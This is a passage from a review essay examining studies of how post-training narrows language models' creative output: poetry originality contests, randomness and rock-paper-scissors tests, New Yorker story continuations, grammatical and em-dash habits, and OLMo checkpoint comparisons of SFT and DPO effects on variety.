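Counting only the winners favours the model with the wider spread, just as an editor's heavy selection does. West and Potts chose this method because people tend to judge art by its best examples. If originality scores again followed a bell curve, with the same average for base and aligned poems but twice the spread for the base model's, one of its five poems would be the most original of the fifteen about 70% of the time. The base model would win all four contests about 24% of the time. So we can't tell from the results whether its typical poem was more original. Its median rank for originality would help, but the paper gives the median only for preference.

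The votes may also have been affected by how similar the aligned poems were to one another. A rater who had already read two poems about lifting fog had good reason to find a third unoriginal and to be more impressed by a different kind of poem. Some of the base model's advantage could therefore come from variety across samples, even though raters judged the poems one pair at a time. Showing each rater only one pair would remove this effect.

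### Random numbers and rock-paper-scissors

The poetry contest was the last of three tests of unpredictability. In the first, West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

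West and Potts raised the temperature for the 8-billion-parameter aligned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed. Much of the extra randomness produced answers that weren't valid numbers.

When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models rarely repeated one. A random sequence of ten has no repeats only about once in 650 tries. Three repeats is the most common result for random sequences, and it was also the most common for the base model. Some of the large aligned models used the eleven possible numbers more evenly overall than the base model, but only because they avoided repeats, which made each new number easier to guess.

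The models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their move probabilities and always played the move most likely to win. A perfectly random player would break even. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Llama-Instruct won 17% and lost 67%. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

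These results apply only partly to art. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play every move with equal probability, but a poet's choices have to be both surprising and coherent. West and Potts argue that the most influential work can't be predictable because art depends on change. That may be true of art history, but it doesn't follow that a less predictable poem is better.

Repetition across samples appears in both tests. Starting every sleep poem with "Softly" is much like answering 7 every time, and both look like mode collapse. A version of Llama with only SFT did better than the other aligned models in most of the game tests, but West and Potts left it out of the poetry contest. If its poems had also ranked between the base model's and the fully aligned models' for originality, the number and poetry results would look much more like they had the same cause.

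### Originality or oddity?

A rater may vote for "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" because it is fresh or because it is strange. Raters were asked about originality but not whether the poem made sense, so the votes don't show which reason they had.

When asked, professional writers distinguish unusual wording from creative wording. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, by Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), 26 writers read short passages of fiction by people and language models and judged individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative only if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The researchers also calculated how unusual each phrase's wording was compared with trillions of words of training text. The writers judged phrases in the most unusual quarter not creative about 91% of the time. Phrases with more unusual wording were less likely to fit their context when one of two open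 models had written them, but not when a person had.

However, the writers thought that only 3% of the phrases they marked as novel made no sense. If the Prolific raters read as carefully, most of the base model's originality votes were probably not for gibberish. Automatic measures can score nonsense as original, so *GENIE* (2026), which scores how far a story departs from a large collection of others, removes incoherent stories first.

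Crowd workers may not read poems the way experts do. In the research that *GPT Poetry* discusses, non-expert readers complained more often that poems by human poets didn't make sense, and gave AI poems higher ratings, partly because they were easier to understand. That fits the pleasantness results for the aligned models. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), non-expert judges did much worse than the AI model Claude 3 Opus at matching a reference ranking of 90 poems.

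Experts and ordinary readers can even have opposite preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing compete against three AI models to imitate acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons, while ordinary readers consistently preferred the AI's. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. We can't infer from these results how experts would rank the base model's coffee poems, but they suggest that the preference column of the table could look very different with other judges.

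An AI judge would be cheap but could introduce its own bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested judges from two model families at successive stages of training. Both base models passed a basic check of whether they could tell which story was more creative, but every post-trained judge failed. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared stories written from complete instructions with stories written from instructions given in pieces. Automated scores slightly favoured the second group for originality, while human ratings leaned towards the first. Neither difference was large, so the disagreement may be noise.

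### Later comparisons

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the poetry contest with human judges. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used three post-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but dropped the base model because its stories were incoherent and ran over the word limit.

Human judges read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When a model had written the reference, the judges picked a different model's story over a person's 91% of the time. This is good evidence that people notice how similar aligned models' plots are, and not just their wording. It doesn't show how much of that similarity was already present in the base models.

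In a small blind test in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), one person compared answers to 149 questions that the base and aligned versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had both answered correctly. The person's choice of the more novel or creative answer agreed with an automatic novelty measure 83% of the time. The questions were factual, so the test is better evidence for the measure than for any claim about poetry.

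The clearest evidence against the contest's result comes from Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*. They asked OLMo-7B and its aligned version for single lines of poetry, giving the base model five examples. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences that didn't occur in the models' training data. For five-token sequences, this share was 0.41 for the base model and 0.71 for the aligned one. The aligned model also scored higher for quality, at 0.62 against 0.39, with GPT-4o as the judge.

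Both findings can be right, because the two studies measure originality differently. If originality means new word sequences, five poems about lifting fog would all count as original as long as each one phrased it in a new way. Padmakumar and colleagues also compared only one pair of models, and their quality score gave points for following the instruction, which aligned models do better. Still, their result suggests that a base model's output may include more of other people's phrases. West and Potts don't report checking the winning poems for copied lines.

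*CreativeInstruct* (2026) used a design that would improve the poetry contest. Three students with technical backgrounds compared the standard aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned to be more creative. They saw five texts from each model at once, so they could notice if a model kept writing the same thing. They judged the new version more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and agreed well with one another. The new version was also an aligned model, so instruction training doesn't have to produce writing as predictable as the standard version's.

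## New Yorker stories continued by four versions of one model

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one model continue short stories at four points in its training. They measured how it paced a story, changed its mood and kept up a voice, which four-line poems are too short to show. They concluded that post-training flattens fiction by making the pace steadier, replacing conflict and surprise with neutral narration, and making stories more alike in style. Their figures mostly support this description of the finished model, but the base model is a less reliable baseline because some of its variety looks like broken text.

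### How the experiment worked

The main collection was 3,023 stories of under 5,000 words that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. Li and colleagues added 230 stories from Tell Me a Story, which 28 recruited writers wrote in workshops from set prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction.

They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and each version of the model wrote five continuations from each cut. This produced about 60,000 *New Yorker* continuations per version, which they compared with the original endings. The four versions were the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 Instruct, an aligned model trained from it.

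The base model received only the story so far. The aligned checkpoints received it inside a chat template, with instructions to finish the story at about the original length and keep its tone, style and narrative voice. All four ran at a temperature of 1.2 and a top-p of 0.95.

### Pace

To measure pace, Li and colleagues turned every sentence into an embedding and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average:

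$$\text{unevenness}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the jumps}}{\text{average jump}}$$

Suppose a passage spends four sentences on the baker's letter, then cuts to his wedding thirty years earlier. Its jumps might measure 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.5. Another passage reaches the wedding through a photograph on the wall and a remark about a ring, with jumps of 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1. The jumps average 1.05 in both passages, but the unevenness is about 0.25 in the abrupt one and 0.05 in the smooth one.

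| *New Yorker* endings | Average unevenness | Below human | Middle 90% of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.104 | – | 0.063 to 0.162 |
| Base | 0.096 | 8.0% | 0.027 to 0.188 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 15.1% | 0.052 to 0.146 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 22.2% | 0.056 to 0.108 |
| RLVR | 0.081 | 22.2% | 0.056 to 0.108 |

The finished model's average jump was slightly longer than the human one, 1.167 against 1.133, but its jumps were more regular. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each ending. The human endings were more uneven in their original order than in a random order by 0.023, and the finished model's by only 0.005. This is good evidence that the measure reflects how people arrange their sentences.

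The base model's 8% shortfall depends on where the story was cut. When given the first 40% of a story, it was almost as uneven as the human authors (0.106 against 0.107), while the DPO checkpoint scored 0.082. At the 90% cut, the base model scored 0.075, slightly below the finished model's 0.078, but these endings are short, so they contain too few jumps to estimate unevenness well. On the two smaller collections, the base model roughly matched the human writers and the finished model again scored lower.

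Li and colleagues use "splicing" for the way human writers continue a story and "bridging" for the way the model does. In one human story, a snorkeller is floating happily when a bell ("Clang! Clang! Ugh!") calls everyone back to the boat for lunch. In the finished model's version, the snorkeller stays in the water, a shadow crosses the sand, and the suspense builds steadily. Unevenness was 0.42 for the human ending and 0.11 for the model's.

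A higher score doesn't mean better writing. An abrupt cut can be clumsy or skilful, and the StoryStar authors, who had no editors, scored at least as high as the *New Yorker* authors (0.110 against 0.104).

### Mood

To measure mood, Li and colleagues used a classifier that gives each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, then grouped the labels. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, while "surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realization. In the baker story, "The council had no right" would probably count as conflict, "Which Friday?" as surprise and curiosity, and "He put the knife down" as neutral.

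| Share of sentences, *New Yorker* endings | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Threat and anxiety | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Everything else | 13.7% | 3.5% | 10.9% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

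The finished model wrote much less conflict and many more neutral sentences than the human authors, but about as much sadness and slightly more fear.

One published example continues a workshop story about a painter who wakes after a room in a painting seemed to become real. In the human author's version, he smells bacon frying in the kitchen. The base model's version begins "Something was terribly wrong." In the finished model's version, he sits up slowly with creaking joints and feels "strangely refreshed". Sentences with conflict or surprise made up 49% of the human ending, 42% of the base model's and 17% of the finished model's.

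The classifier put only 66% of test sentences in the right group. Li and colleagues estimated that errors at this rate would make the gap between the human and finished-model endings look smaller than it is. That estimate assumes the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of endings. It might not hold for garbled text, which matters for the base model.

### Style

The style measure uses another embedding model, trained to capture a sentence's style rather than its content. It should place "The council wants the oven gone by Friday" close to "The ferry leaves at six", and the oven sentence rewritten in legal language far from both.

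Li and colleagues averaged the style embeddings in each ending and measured how much these averages varied from story to story. They also measured the distance between the human and model sentences as two whole sets:

$$\text{distance}=\bar{k}_{HH}+\bar{k}_{MM}-2\,\bar{k}_{HM}$$

Here k̄ is the average similarity between two sentences, both human (HH), both from the model (MM) or one of each (HM). The distance is zero if the two sets have the same distribution of styles.

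| *New Yorker* endings | Style distance from human | Style variance, human = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors', while the finished model's varied about half as much as theirs. The finished model's style was also roughly twice as far from human style as the base model's.

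These two results partly measure the same thing, because a set of very similar model sentences has a high k̄_MM, which increases the distance. Suppose the human sentences have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. If a base model's sentences have an average similarity of 0.3 both to one another and to the human sentences, the distance is 0.2. If post-training raises the first figure to 0.8 and the second to 0.4, the distance rises to 0.5, even though the model's typical sentence is now more like a human one. The increase is still meaningful, because the writing of a magazine's hundreds of contributors differs from writing in a single voice, but it doesn't necessarily mean that each sentence sounds less human.

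### One voice for three kinds of story

In the original human writing, the *New Yorker* stories differed sharply in style from the other two collections. The largest style distance between any two collections was 0.61 for the human endings and 0.01 for the finished model's. The gap in conflict and surprise between the most and least emotional collections shrank from 17.8 percentage points to 3.3, and the gap in unevenness fell by 62%.

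The finished model ended a *New Yorker* story and a StoryStar story in almost the same style, even though its prompt included at least 40% of each story and an explicit instruction to keep the same voice. This is the study's best evidence that post-training narrows a model's range of voice. It also fits Milička and colleagues' finding that some aligned Llama continuations scored nearly the same on their scales, whatever the source.

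The shared style was much closer to the amateur and workshop fiction. The style distance from the human endings fell from 0.088 with the base model to 0.018 with the finished one for Tell Me a Story, and from 0.024 to 0.018 for StoryStar. A StoryStar author might therefore find that the aligned model matches the site's usual style well, while a *New Yorker* author would notice a change of voice in the ending.

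### Is this just good editing?

A good editor also cuts melodrama and steadies erratic prose, so perhaps post-training does the same job. Li and colleagues reply that the finished model overshoots, ending up further from human levels of emotion than the base model was. Their own figures contradict this for conflict and surprise:

| Percentage points from human, *New Yorker* endings | Base | RLVR |
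|---|---|---|
| Conflict | +26.7 | −12.3 |
| Surprise and curiosity | +11.5 | −8.0 |
| Neutral | −15.5 | +16.4 |

The finished model is closer than the base model to the human level on conflict and surprise, and the two are about equally far from it on neutral narration. Across all six groups, 38% of the base model's sentences would need different labels to match the human proportions, compared with 21% of the finished model's. The SFT checkpoint comes closest, at 12%.

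The overshooting claim is slightly stronger when the shares are compared as ratios. The base model's share of conflict was 2.3 times the human share, and the human share was 2.6 times the finished model's. But the finished model's ratio is clearly closer to the human share on neutral narration, so neither way of counting puts it further from the human share on all three.

Li and colleagues can reply better with their other measures. *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, yet post-training moved the model's style further from the magazine's and made the pace too even. The magazine's contributors also still sound different from one another after editing, whereas the finished model's endings varied only about half as much.

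These measurements don't show whether readers would mind. Li and colleagues ran no reader tests and make no claim about story quality. Ordinary readers might prefer the smoother endings, as West and Potts's raters often preferred the more pleasant poems. A useful test would show readers several endings by the same model at once, as in the *CreativeInstruct* comparison.

### The base model's extra variety

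The base model's *New Yorker* endings averaged 498 words and 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human endings and 15 for the finished model's. The program that split the text into sentences looked for closing punctuation followed by a capital letter or an opening quotation mark or bracket, so it would count a long stretch of badly punctuated text as one sentence.

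The temperature of 1.2 may have contributed. It is above the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model, so it probably increased both the variety and the errors in the model's output.

The extra conflict is suspicious too. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are over-represented in web text, but that should have made the base model write too much conflict in all three collections. It was close to the human level in the other two (12.2% against 11.2% for Tell Me a Story, and 9.7% against 9.9% for StoryStar). More likely, something went wrong with many of the *New Yorker* continuations and the classifier labelled the results as annoyance or confusion. Outsiders can't check this because copyright prevents Li and colleagues from publishing those continuations.

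The difference in prompts also explains much of the drop in style variance. In a control test, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same continuation instruction, written as plain text without a chat template. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, its style variance fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70, compared with 0.37 for the finished model. The instruction reduced the variance by a factor of 4.3, and post-training and the chat template together reduced it by a further factor of 1.9.

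This is another example of document framing. But the instruction barely changed the base model's style variance on the other two collections, which is another sign that its *New Yorker* continuations were unusual. The instruction also didn't make the pace more even, so it can't explain that part of the flattening. Li and colleagues don't report the control's style distance from human writing, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.52 remains partly unexplained.

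None of the other base models they tested had this extra variety:

| Style variance, *New Yorker* endings, human = 1 | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.47 | 0.09 |

These three base models varied less than human authors on all three collections. Across the nine combinations of model and collection, the aligned version had lower style variance in five and higher in four, but conflict, surprise and unevenness of pace fell in all nine. In *New Yorker* endings, all three aligned models were further from human style than their base models. So only the Olmo results support the claim that a base model varies more than human authors, but there is broader evidence that aligned models write calmer and more evenly paced fiction.

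Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints avoids most of these problems, because both had the same instructions and wrote endings of similar length. Among five endings for the same story, style variance was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT and 0.37 times after DPO. Preference optimization therefore seems to have narrowed Olmo's style further, though other experiments show more fully what each stage does.

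### Grammar

Researchers can also study voice by counting grammatical features, without an embedding model or an emotion classifier. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave models about the first 500 words of articles, fiction, scripts, blogs and transcripts, and had them write about 500 more. They tested the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and counted how often each of 66 features appeared per 1,000 words.

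All the aligned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. These clauses attach an extra action to a sentence, as in "Wiping his hands, the baker read the letter, frowning at the date." The aligned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as humans did. Nominalizations turn actions and qualities into nouns, so that "the council removed the oven" becomes "the removal of the oven". The Llama base models were closer to human rates on both. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models showed much the same patterns, so increasing the model's size did not fix the problem.

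Vocabulary followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did, while the Llama base models' word frequencies were closest to human ones. But the smaller base model used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single document.

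Reinhart and colleagues dropped a text from the comparison if any of the six models failed to continue it properly. In one of their two collections, this removed about 31% of 12,000 texts, presumably including many of the base models' worst failures. The results therefore describe base models when they work, which is probably what matters to a writer who discards bad continuations. As in the *New Yorker* study, only the aligned models received an instruction.

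Milička and colleagues found that fiction may be especially vulnerable. When they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode with the chat version, scores on two scales, including the one for narrative, shifted mainly in humour, mystery, romance and general fiction, and hardly at all in news and academic writing. The completion version had also gone through RLHF, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

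In one example, the models continue a memoir whose author admits to using the word "hope" as a kind of advance apology. The Llama base model keeps the hesitant, conversational tone and writes about avoiding commitment. GPT-4.5 turns to "deep, soul-sustaining hope" and piles up adjectives. Both passages are fluent, but only Llama's sounds like the memoir's author.

The prompt affected voice here too. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a long set of instructions leaked from ChatGPT, its style became closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. Some of what users hear as a model's voice may therefore come from text the company adds to the start of every conversation.

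Essays also lose personal voice when people write them with AI help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that pronouns were half as common in these essays as in ones people wrote themselves, while adjectives were a third more common. The study did not compare base and aligned models, so it doesn't show how much of the change comes from post-training. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer aligned ones, which mixes the effect of alignment with several years of other changes. It notes that there has been little research on how post-training affects grammatical variety.

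### Em dashes

Not every habit that readers associate with AI is a general result of alignment. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in short essays by aligned models from five developers, with these results for some of them:

| Essays without formatting instructions | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | 7.0 |
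| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters (Meta) | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 |

Em dash rates in the human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate would not be unusual for some authors. In a second test, telling GPT-4.1 to avoid em dashes and formatting such as headings and lists only lowered its rate from 11.5 to 3.9.

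Freeburg also compared the base and aligned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the aligned model used none in 9,241. At the base model's rate, the aligned model would have had about a 1% chance of producing none. This calculation assumes that each dash is independent, but all four could have come from a single essay.

Post-training seems to have removed a habit from Llama that readers take as a sign of AI. To explain the high rates in other models, Freeburg proposes that models learn to use dashes from documents written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses the habit. The Llama comparison fits this, but testing whether post-training strengthens the habit would require the base version of a model that overuses dashes, which Freeburg didn't have.

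The linguist Karolina Rudnicka argued in Scientific American in 2025 that chatbots have idiolects, the habits of wording and grammar that distinguish one speaker from another. Reinhart and colleagues also found such differences between models. The GPT-4o models used words like "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while every Llama 3 model used them less. That includes the Llama base models, so at least one of these habits existed before post-training.

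## Which stage of post-training narrows the writing: the OLMo experiments

To find out which stage of post-training narrows a model's writing, researchers need a copy of the model saved after each stage. Meta publishes a base version and an aligned version of each Llama 3.1 model, but comparing the two can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimization. Researchers can separate these effects with the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute publishes their intermediate checkpoints and training data.

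Earlier studies had pointed to different stages. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Yun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by O'Mahony and colleagues as evidence that SFT alone reduces variety, while Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the effect of the reward step on creative tasks, and both could be right. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) concluded that alignment reduces the conceptual diversity of language models, but they compared only base and aligned models, not the stages in between. janus had already found that text-davinci-002 narrowed without RLHF, so a single method was unlikely to be the cause.

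The OLMo experiments also seem to conflict. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the largest drop in variety at DPO, while Karouzos and colleagues found it at SFT. However, the two teams used models trained on different data and measured different kinds of variety.

### The drop at DPO in OLMo and OLMo 2

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and OLMo 2. They used the same set-up as in their comparison of base and aligned models, with stories of up to 500 tokens, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They generated 2,650 stories per checkpoint and compared them with 2,650 human stories written for the same prompts.

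Variety fell at SFT and again at DPO, while RLVR had little effect. The drop was much steeper at DPO than at SFT on recall and MAUVE, the two measures that compare the model's stories with the human ones across all the prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues present these results only as graphs, so the exact size of each drop is unclear.

The change of prompt makes the finding about DPO stronger. The chat template was used for every checkpoint except the base model, so its introduction coincided with SFT and probably made the SFT drop look larger than it was. The template can't explain the further drop at DPO, because the checkpoints before and after DPO both used it.

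Peeperkorn and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences about how a model should respond provides an especially strong signal. They also speculate that RLVR did so little because DPO had reduced the model's ability to learn anything new. They didn't test either explanation.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could better separate the effects of training method from those of data, because the Allen Institute trained several kinds of model from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think and Instruct models both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The RL-Zero models went through only reinforcement learning.

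| Model | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million answers with reasoning, from two other models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) | About 200,000 pairs |
| Instruct | About 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | About 260,000 pairs, including longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models |
| RL-Zero | None | None |

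The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including news summaries, stories, programming, mathematics and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint produced 16 outputs per prompt. The next table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, measured by average embedding distance over all 15 tasks.

| Change, as a share of the base model's variety | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
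|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues think the Think model lost so much variety early, during SFT, because its training answers came from two similarly trained models. Such models tend to write similar answers, and SFT teaches the new model to imitate them, so little variety was left for DPO to remove. The Instruct data came from more sources, so more variety survived SFT and DPO could remove more of it.

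They also explain why DPO might change a model less if it has already narrowed. If the preferred and rejected answers are nearly the same, DPO has little difference to learn from. This is plausible, but the Think and Instruct data differ in too many other ways to test it. A direct test would train one base model on answers from two sources and a copy of it on answers from ten, keeping everything else the same.

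The institute started Instruct's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so the 38% loss in the table is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The Think data removed 62% of the base model's variety, then the Instruct data restored 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that SFT can increase the variety of a model that has already narrowed, but it doesn't show how much variety the Instruct data would have removed if applied directly to the base model.

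### Stories lose most of their variety at SFT

The contrast between Think and Instruct almost disappears for fiction. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts from the same Reddit collection as Peeperkorn and colleagues, with 16 stories per prompt, so the highest possible Vendi score is 16. The last column shows how often an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the checkpoint's story to the base model's.

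| Story prompts | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Lexical diversity | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
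| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.523 to 0.546 | 6.7 to 7.0 | 0.29 to 0.40 | 49% to 55% |

Sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as seven completely different ones, while sixteen from either finished model were as varied as two or three. By embedding distance, Think lost 56% of the base model's variety at SFT and 6% at DPO, and Instruct lost 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO. DPO reduced variety more than SFT did on only six of the fifteen Instruct tasks, including news summaries and questions about code, and those six account for much of the 23% average.

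The figures for DPO are small partly because little variety remained after SFT. DPO removed 15% of that remaining variety from the Think stories and 18% from the Instruct stories. These proportions are similar, and DPO might remove much more from a model that entered the stage with most of its variety intact.

The more varied sources in the Instruct data restored only 12% of the diversity that stories had lost with the Think data, compared with a median of 40% across all the tasks. Data from many sources doesn't necessarily include a wide range of stories, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't test a version with more fiction. Their advice to draw SFT answers from more models is reasonable but unproven for a developer who wants varied stories.

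The RL-Zero models kept their variety mainly because the training hardly changed their stories. They were rewarded for mathematics, code, following instructions or general requests, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. These models can't show what reinforcement learning would do to variety if it rewarded good fiction.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think model's stories were alike because it reasons before writing. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model began the story at once. The average distance between stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, which recovered about 13% of the lost variety. The judge preferred these stories to the base model's 93.3% of the time, down from 97.3% with reasoning. Planning may therefore make the stories somewhat more uniform in shape, but most of the narrowing remained without it.

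### New words for the same story

Most of the rise in lexical diversity came at SFT, which is also when the stories became much more alike. For example, one story about a baker might begin "Flour hung in the cold air" and another "The ovens ticked as they warmed", but both might then introduce a widower who learns to forgive his son.

The low temperature exaggerated the rise. When Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at its recommended settings, which include a top-p of 0.7, its lexical diversity on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23, still less than half the finished models' scores.

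They also used a classifier to detect contradictions between outputs. A score above 1 means that sentences in the same position contradict each other more than they agree. The base model's stories scored 1.16, the finished Think model's 1.12 and the finished Instruct model's 1.02. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the aligned models still write logically distinct stories. But this is weak evidence when the outputs are fiction, because stories with the same plot can contradict each other in their details. For example, "The baker lived alone" contradicts "The baker's wife was already awake".

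### What the judge's preference can show

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the aligned stories, and Karouzos and colleagues presented each pair in both orders to reduce order bias. But the judge was itself an aligned model, and because it saw only one pair at a time, it could not penalize 16 stories for sharing an ending. Karouzos and colleagues treat the results as supplementary, noting that AI judges have known limitations on creative work.

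A high win rate against the base model is also weak evidence that the stories are good, since nearly any complete story would beat an output that loops or drifts. The judge already preferred the SFT stories to the base model's at least 93% of the time, so DPO could raise the win rate by at most seven points. Comparing the SFT and DPO stories directly would better show whether DPO's gain in quality was worth the loss of variety.

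For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated useful variety from error by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. On a test of precise instructions, such as keeping to a word limit, more than 80% of the lost variety was among correct answers. On one of the programming tests, the figure was under 10%, because most of the base model's variety came from failed programs. Stories can't be marked correct or incorrect, so this method can't be used to determine whether the variety they lose is mostly useful, as on the instruction test, or mostly error, as on the programming test.

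### Why the studies point to different stages

The difference in training data may be enough to explain the disagreement. OLMo and OLMo 2 had different SFT data from Olmo 3 Think, whose SFT answers came from only two models. If the earlier data was less uniform, more variety would have remained until DPO. Even within the Olmo 3 family, the drop at DPO ranged from 2% to 63% across the Instruct tasks that lost variety at that stage, so it isn't safe to assume that DPO has one fixed effect.

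The studies also measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared the 16 stories that a model wrote for a single prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues emphasize a drop at DPO in recall and MAUVE, which compare the model's whole collection with human stories. Suppose that after SFT a model ends all its baker stories with a reconciliation and all its ghost stories with a death, but after DPO it ends both kinds with a reconciliation. The stories for each prompt would be no more alike, but the whole collection would cover less of what people write. Style variance in the *New Yorker* endings by a larger Olmo model also fell more at DPO than at SFT.

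The human-written openings in Peeperkorn and colleagues' prompts could also hide some of the narrowing at SFT, because a model that follows 50 different openings closely will produce varied stories even if it has lost much of its own variety.

Temperature can change the apparent timing of the loss too. Suppose a model has eight possible plots for the baker story. The base model gives them equal chances. After SFT, one plot has a 30% chance and the other seven have 10% each. After DPO, one has a 70% chance and the others share the remaining 30%. The effective number of plots, calculated as the exponential of the entropy, is:

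| Stage | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| After SFT | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| After DPO | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Share of the total loss that came at SFT | 17% | 37% |

SFT accounts for more of the loss at the lower temperature, although the model is the same in both columns. Real sampling applies temperature to tokens, not whole plots, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. DPO still accounts for the larger share at both temperatures in the example, so temperature alone may not reconcile the two studies.

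Karouzos and colleagues checked the effect of temperature by rerunning only the base model. At the recommended settings, its Vendi score on stories was 7.9 instead of 6.9, so the lower temperature had slightly understated its variety. This supports their conclusion that temperature didn't create the gap between base and aligned models. But the check doesn't show whether SFT and DPO would account for the same shares of the lost variety if every checkpoint ran at a temperature of 1.

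### A measure based on prediction

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested OLMo 2 again with a measure that doesn't use embeddings. A separate base model reads several answers to the same prompt, one after another. If the answers resemble each other, the later ones become easier to predict. The score is

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar{h}}$$

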